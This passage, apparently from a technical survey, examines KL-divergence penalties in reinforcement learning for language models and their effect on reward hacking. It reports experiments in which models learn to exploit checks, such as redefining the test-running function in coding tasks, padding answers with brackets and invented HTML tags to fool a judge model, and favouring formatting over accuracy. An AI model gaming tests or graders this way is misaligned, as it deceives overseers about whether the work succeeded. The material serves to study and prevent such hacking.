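Each round moves the policy at most 0.40 nats of KL divergence from its reference, and the five divergences total less than 0.9 nats. Yet the final policy is almost 6 nats from the base policy, which is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would see it fall in the last round, when the average true reward was at its lowest.

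R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400 steps. If every period had reached its optimum, the run would have been equivalent to one with a β of about 0.00004. This matters little for a pass/fail reward, because at β = 0.001 the optimum of a single period already multiplies the odds of passing by e^1000. The optimum's KL divergence from the base policy also can't exceed the logarithm of one over the base pass rate.

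Resets matter because real runs do not follow this ideal path and can accumulate far more divergence than the optimum requires. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss, so the policy changes less and less. Its remedy is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restart the optimizer. After a reset, a policy that had been penalized 0.1 points for 100 nats of divergence has no penalty and can move again.

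*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically resets the reference for a similar reason. Its training rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Moving the reference keeps changes gradual while the model makes progress, so the penalty works much like clipping.

### Estimates with the wrong gradient

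Even with a fixed reference, a reported β may not describe the penalty that training applied. A language model has too many possible responses for the KL divergence to be computed exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. The three common estimates are k1, k2 and k3. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that an estimate can have the right average but the wrong gradient, the direction in which training changes the model.

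The KL divergence depends on the policy through both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response occurs. When a program differentiates an estimate of the divergence in the loss, it treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the policy's effect on how often they occur. The table shows the results for responses sampled from the current policy.

| Estimate | Formula | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
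|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln(π/π₀) | KL(π ‖ π₀) | Zero |
| k2 | ½ · (ln(π/π₀))² | Not a KL divergence | That of KL(π ‖ π₀) |
| k3 | ln(π/π₀) + π₀/π − 1 | KL(π ‖ π₀) | That of KL(π₀ ‖ π) |

Putting k1 in the loss adds no penalty on average, only noise. The gradient of ln π, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is zero because probabilities add up to one. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows this in training. With k1, the policy drifted without restraint and the estimated divergence became negative, which a KL divergence can never be. Training with k3 had sudden gradient spikes, while training with k2 was stable. *REINFORCE++* (2025) also recommends k2 for the loss, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradients of all three estimators with the same results.

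The older method, which subtracts β times k1 from the reward, doesn't have this problem, because the reinforcement learning update accounts for how often each response occurs. GRPO normally puts k3 in the loss, as *DeepSeek-R1* does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that k3 also gives a biased gradient when it is used in the reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that implementations vary in where and how they apply the penalty, so you can't tell from the algorithm's name which penalty a run used.

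With k3 in the loss, training aims at a different optimum. Tang and Munos give it as

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For the four-response prompt with β = 5, the tilted policy gives the overrated response D 0.6% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.66. The formula for k3 puts D at 47%, with an average true reward of about −2.

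As an earlier example showed, the reversed divergence rises little when a rare response becomes common. A run with k3 in the loss can therefore lose much of the ordinary penalty's protection against rare exploits. The interpretation of the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior also does not apply to the optimum of such a run.

This calculation treats a whole response as one action, but programs usually apply the estimate to each token. Tang and Munos point out that such a loss leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later tokens. Even if the estimate is correct at every token, the loss gives only part of the gradient for the whole response. The missing part includes the extra divergence a model incurs by continuing instead of stopping, which is why a penalty in the loss, unlike PPO's penalty, does not discourage long responses.

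How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at a given divergence. They suggest this was because the policy stayed close enough to its reference for the two directions of KL divergence to be nearly equal. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that was far from it. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but k3 barely reduced it. They expect the choice of gradient might also matter in long reasoning runs, but did not test this.

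DeepSeek has since changed its estimate. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that k3 gives very large weights to sampled tokens that are now much less likely than under the reference model. For example, a token whose probability has fallen from 50% to 0.1% gets about 500 times the weight of an ordinary token. DeepSeek now multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. Differentiating this ratio adds the missing effect on how often tokens occur, which makes the gradient correct at each token.

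### How far training moves a model

Accuracy alone gives a minimum distance. Sorting responses into correct and incorrect can't increase the KL divergence, and neither can pooling the problems. R1-Zero's improvement on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore requires an average divergence from its base policy of at least

0.779 · ln(0.779/0.156) + 0.221 · ln(0.221/0.844) ≈ 0.96 nats

on those problems. The actual distance could be hundreds of times larger, because the style and length of the reasoning also changed.

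*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) roughly indicates the change per token. It studied ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that went through prolonged training with a KL penalty and reference resets, and measured how well the versions before and after training predicted reasoning written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems that only one of the two versions could solve, training changed the average log-probability by between 0.07 and 0.25 nats per token, usually downwards. Over 10,000 tokens, that would be 700 to 2,500 nats. These figures are not KL divergences, because neither version wrote the text, but they suggest that 0.01 nats per token is not an unreasonably high assumption.

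Other evidence suggests that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found the pattern described earlier across several model families and types of problem: trained models did better when given one attempt, while base models did better when given many. The paper concludes that the base models can already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models use. Imitating a stronger model, though, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

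Wu and colleagues tracked which problems each model solved. A later version of ProRL, given at least 1,024 attempts at each problem, solved 48 that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. In one graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy on the first attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. All the other trained models they tested also lost more problems than they gained overall, though often by a small margin.

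Defenders of longer training reply that this pattern appears mainly in domains where the base model is already well trained. Wu and colleagues find some support for this, since ProRL kept its advantage on three puzzle tasks at the largest number of attempts shown. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

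Tests with thousands of attempts may also overstate what base models can do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some checks cover only the final answer, so even rare lucky guesses can affect the results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and uniform random guessing would find the right one within 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. Success after that many attempts is weak evidence that the base model can produce the reasoning.

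The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO, whose standard recipe has no penalty. With 256 attempts per problem, the model newly failed more problems than it newly solved on four of six mathematics benchmarks. Supervised training on the same dataset caused no net loss on any of them. In all these runs, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, so the model rarely learns something its base policy almost never does.

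### A tendency to stay close

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether learning from its own samples keeps a model close to where it started. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, or fixed examples. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less from the starting model. They also kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the models trained on fixed examples lost much of theirs.

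To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from fixed data, and one method in each pair also used incorrect answers. Learning from the model's own samples kept the KL divergence small whether or not the method used incorrect answers.

The divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The best predictor was KL(base policy ‖ trained policy), the reverse of the usual penalty. This version rises steeply when a model stops doing things that the base policy does.

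The finding seems to conflict with *APO*, where models trained without a penalty did worse on general benchmarks. Both results can be right, because a model that learns from its own samples can stay closer to its starting model than one trained on fixed examples, but still move further from it than it would with a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models.

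The result is supported by a theorem about training on a pass/fail reward. Under the theorem, training converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting point if the available policies form a convex set and some further conditions hold. The argument treats training as two alternating steps. The first restricts the current policy to its passing responses, and the second finds the nearest policy that the model can represent. A real network's policies do not form a convex set, because the network usually cannot represent a mixture of two of them.

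Ordinary gradient ascent can also miss the closest policy in a very simple case. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each of three responses. Under the base policy, two passing responses have probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a failing one has 60%. The gradient for each passing response's score is proportional to its current probability, so the more common one's score rises faster. With small, exact steps, training eventually puts all the probability on the more common response, and the resulting policy is 1.20 nats from the base policy. The closest policy that always passes would keep the 3 to 1 ratio between the two passing responses and be 0.92 nats away.

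A tendency to stay close to the base policy also offers little protection against exploits that the base policy already uses occasionally. By the standard of the many-attempts tests, a behaviour that appears once in 2,000 responses is within the base model's abilities, and a policy that always shows it can be only 7.6 nats from the base policy. If a check accepts an exploit, training reinforces it just as it reinforced correct graph colourings. R1-Zero's training sampled about 5.3 million responses, so an exploit that the base policy uses once in 100,000 responses would have appeared about 50 times even if training had not made it more frequent.

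## Whether the penalty reduces reward hacking in experiments

In experiments that measure reward hacking directly, a KL penalty can prevent a collapse when the proxy reward is easy to exploit, but it can also hold back learning when the proxy is mostly right. Other restraints have often worked better. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and few published experiments vary the penalty's strength, β, while counting how often a model uses a known exploit.

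In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared language models trained with a KL penalty, a penalty on the gradient, or neither.

### Sharp peaks in the proxy

The gradient penalty is based on the idea that hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change to a response greatly changes its score. For example, a judge model might give a wrong answer a high score only when the answer has a particular format. If similar responses have similar true rewards, a large gap between their proxy rewards must be an error.

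Ackermann and colleagues make this precise for reward models that learn from comparisons. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses never differ by more than D. Let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy are similar but have proxy rewards more than K apart, where K is larger than D. The reward model's average prediction loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

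2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. With K = 3, D = 1 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.01 nats.

Training can keep P low by ending at a flat optimum, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the average proxy reward. The proof of this step assumes a normal distribution over continuous actions, so it does not strictly cover language models. The inequality also works in only one direction, because sharp peaks imply errors but a flat region can be wrong too. For example, a reward model that adds the same bonus to every long answer has no sharp peak for training to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even cause hacking if a proxy has flat but incorrect maxima.

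To favour flat optima, they penalize the squared length of the gradient. Each update has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss at the current parameters.
2. Shift the parameters by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001, and compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same responses.
3. Return to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The quotient (g₂ − g₁)/ε approximates the direction in which the squared gradient length grows fastest, and the update moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the second gradient adds little time, because sampling responses takes much longer than updating the model. In one mathematics experiment, sampling took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the gradient penalty and 0.06 seconds without it.

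### Results against a KL penalty

The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. Preference scores are win rates against reference answers, and mathematics scores are true accuracies on grade-school word problems.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
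| Preferences, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Preferences, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the preference experiments, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final answers, so the win rates measure agreement with that model, not with people. Ackermann and colleagues tried β from 0.03 to 0.15 for the two smaller models, and 0.05 and 0.1 for the largest. They repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time. With the most accurate of the three reward models, however, a KL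 penalty with reference resets did best.

In these runs, the KL penalty seems to have done more than end training sooner, whereas Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty works like stopping early. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, so the unpenalized runs could also stop before hacking became severe. The penalty still added between 4 and 9 points.

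The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting. Without a penalty, the smallest model prioritized formatting over accuracy, which Ackermann and colleagues consider a kind of hacking. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.05 lowered its accuracy by a further 8 percentage points. A program checked the answers, so the reward had few errors for the model to exploit, and the penalty mostly slowed learning.

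The penalty helped far more when a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers. The judge was given the correct solution and scored each answer's correctness from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to write excessive brackets and invent HTML tags, and the judge's scores rose while accuracy fell. The larger policy ended at 1.9% accuracy, well below where it started. A KL penalty with the same β prevented this collapse, but accuracy was still 17 points lower than with the same penalty and the rule-based check.

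The gradient's length increased as the reward hacking began, so developers could treat an increase as a warning without needing the true rewards. This warning would not detect a policy moving into a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

On a harder set of mathematics problems, Ackermann and colleagues tested only the gradient penalty against no penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% accuracy with the gradient penalty and 54.8% without it. Without the penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Ackermann and colleagues interpret this drop as reward hacking, with the model focusing on easy problems. Ordinary overtraining could also explain the drop, since the model earned most of its reward for correct answers.

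The mathematics comparisons probably understate what a KL penalty can do. Ackermann and colleagues took β and γ from the preference experiments without tuning either. They tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and for no penalty, but don't report doing so for the KL penalty. They also put the KL penalty in the loss, where the common estimates of it have the wrong gradient, instead of in the reward. A better β or a correct gradient might close part of the gap.

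The gradient penalty may also be less dependable than it appears from the table. In a single-run summarization test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient penalty's best score was 58.4%. A tuned KL penalty scored 62.2% with the same model in the main summarization experiment, though the two results may not be comparable.

### Why resetting the reference helps

The summarization experiment tested reference resets, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. Replacing the reference every 200 steps raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen model. The win rate rose by 8 points for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

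In theory, several rounds with resets have the same optimum as one round with a smaller β. To test whether this fully explains the benefit of resets, Ackermann and colleagues compared a run with β = 0.3 and resets to one with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. After 1,200 steps, the two policies had similar proxy rewards, but the one trained with resets had a much higher true reward. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resets.

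They attribute the difference to flatness. After each reset, the gradient grows sharply and the proxy reward rises. Once the proxy reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the optimum becomes flatter, and the reward model's errors on the policy's own responses decrease. The next round then starts where the proxy is more accurate. Longer rounds gave better results, which is consistent with this explanation. But these quantities changed together during training, so the experiment does not show that flatness caused the improvement.

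Closeness to the pretrained model cannot explain the benefit, because each reset discards the old reference model. The two runs should have approached the same optimum, so the difference in their true rewards must come from the paths they took during training.

### Hacked responses as outliers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues propose penalizing unusual responses instead of unusual token probabilities. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and computes the reward from that list. It is trained to keep information in the list that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. This is meant to remove irrelevant features that a policy could exploit, such as length.

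They found that hacked responses tend to lie far from the base policy's responses in this compressed space. They measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each number normally varies and which numbers vary together:

distance² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Here z is the list for one response, and m and S are the average and covariance of the lists for the base policy's responses.

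Suppose there are only two numbers, length and detail, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A response that is 2 standard deviations above average on both has a squared distance of 4.2, which is unremarkable because long answers are usually detailed. A response that is 2 above average in length and 2 below average in detail has a squared distance of 80.

If the base policy's lists follow a normal distribution, the squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large as a given response's. InfoRM flags the response when this probability is below a threshold such as 1%. For lists of two numbers, a 1% threshold flags squared distances above 9.2. The share of flagged responses, called the Mahalanobis outlier probability, indicates how severe the hacking is. It should be about 1% for the base policy, and developers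 can use a rise above this to tune training or stop it.

Miao and colleagues also penalize the distance during reinforcement learning. They argue that a KL penalty restricts the policy too much because it acts on token probabilities. Their penalty allows any wording whose compressed representation stays ordinary. They report that adding this penalty to InfoRM gave better results than InfoRM alone in evaluations by GPT-4.

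They report the outlier pattern for four language models and 15 datasets, but GPT-4 also decided which responses counted as hacked. Some kinds of hacking would not produce outliers. For example, if the base policy is sometimes overcautious and the reward model favours caution, a policy can become overcautious in every answer while each answer remains typical of the base policy. A KL penalty would at least penalise the increase in overcautious answers.

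The outlier penalty does not avoid the impossibility theorem either. It depends only on the response, so subtracting it from the proxy reward gives another proxy, and the theorem applies to that one too. The new proxy may still have fewer errors that training can find.

### How cheaply a known exploit becomes common

Hacking is easier to count in coding environments with a deliberate flaw, because a program can check whether the model used the exploit. In one such environment, a solution could pass by redefining the function that runs the tests. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tried this in 0.09% of responses before training and in about 93% after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In 79% of responses after training, the solution passed only because of the exploit.

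Such an increase requires at least

0.93 · ln(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 · ln(0.07/0.9991) ≈ 6.3 nats

so a limit of 10 nats per response would not prevent it. Training also had ample opportunity to find the exploit. The model began to use it regularly after 80 to 100 steps. With 256 responses per step, the first 80 steps would have included about 18 attempts even at the original rate.

A stronger penalty can keep the exploit rare, but it also limits honest improvement. Suppose the base policy solves a problem honestly 1% of the time and exploits the tests 0.09% of the time, and every pass earns 1 point. With β = 0.4, the exact optimum exploits the tests only 1% of the time, but it solves the problem honestly only 11% of the time. With β = 0.05, it solves the problem honestly 92% of the time and exploits the tests 8% of the time. The ratio of honest solutions to exploits is the same as the base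 policy's in both cases, as it is for any pass/fail reward.

Other interventions were also tested in the same environment. Lowering the reward whenever a perfect detector found an exploit kept hacking near zero without harming legitimate performance. Discarding the exploiting responses instead left a hacking rate of 0.9%. A detector based on the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time during training, but using it to lower rewards also prevented hacking. Telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable, in the hope that it would not use them without that permission, worked in some runs and failed in others. These comparisons did not include a range of KL coefficients.

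In other coding environments, open-weight models learned to exploit known flaws despite a KL penalty during training and an instruction in the prompt not to exploit them. The models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems, so exploits were almost the only way to earn reward. The penalty was also the reversed kind that GRPO normally uses, so the result is weak evidence about the ordinary KL penalty.

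### A controlled sweep in a toy model

Li, Pandey and Chen varied β in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a task with a known exploit. Their transformer had about 100,000 parameters, few enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. It learned 64 multiplication problems with two-digit answers. The exploit was that the automatic check also accepted one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and on average 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong.

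The exact optimum under a KL penalty would keep the share of accepted answers that are wrong at 12.8% for every β. Training without a penalty changed that share. When each wrong answer was acceptable on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97%. When the same wrong answer was acceptable on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though it varied widely between runs, and accuracy reached only 84%. The contrast was greater with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 percentage points in the first case and rose by 66 in the second.

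The difference between narrow and widespread exploits arises because all the problems share parameters. Training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes the model more likely to produce that answer on other problems, and training on one that rejects it has the opposite effect. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference disappeared.

For the exploit that worked on only one problem, raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong accepted answers back to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without a penalty was removing the exploit, and the penalty preserved it by pulling the policy towards the base policy's mixture. If training instead makes an exploit more common, the same pull should limit the increase.

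Redefining a test function works on nearly every coding problem, so it resembles a widespread exploit. On a problem that the base policy solves honestly at least 1% of the time, the optimal policy would use such an exploit in at most about 8% of responses, far below the 93% that training reached. Li, Pandey and Chen suggest that the difference between narrow and widespread exploits may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. They have not tested this on real language models, and in their experiments the learning rate also affected whether hacking rose or fell.

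They also trained a model with both kinds of exploit present and compared two repairs to the check that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Accuracy was 8 points higher after removing the widespread exploit than after removing the narrow ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The proxy reward stayed high after either repair, so it would not have revealed the difference.

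### Penalizing changes on the prompt alone

How well a penalty works can also depend on what it compares. Laidlaw and colleagues had already found that their χ² penalty outperformed the usual regularization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* keeps the KL divergence but applies it only to the prompt. A language model predicts each next token of a prompt as it processes it, and the penalty discourages changes to those predictions during training without directly limiting the response. In three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, and accuracy on the real task stayed the same or improved.

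Two further experiments suggest that the method works because models learn to hack partly by representing the task differently before they begin to answer. In the first, adjusting the model's internal activations on the prompt gave a better combination of low hacking and high accuracy than adjusting them on the response. In the second, swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking or reduce it.

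This penalty provides none of the guarantees of a KL ball, because a policy could in principle predict every prompt exactly as the base policy does and still respond completely differently. The low hacking rates must therefore depend on how a network's shared parameters link how it processes a prompt to how it responds. The theorems about distance between policies do not describe this link.
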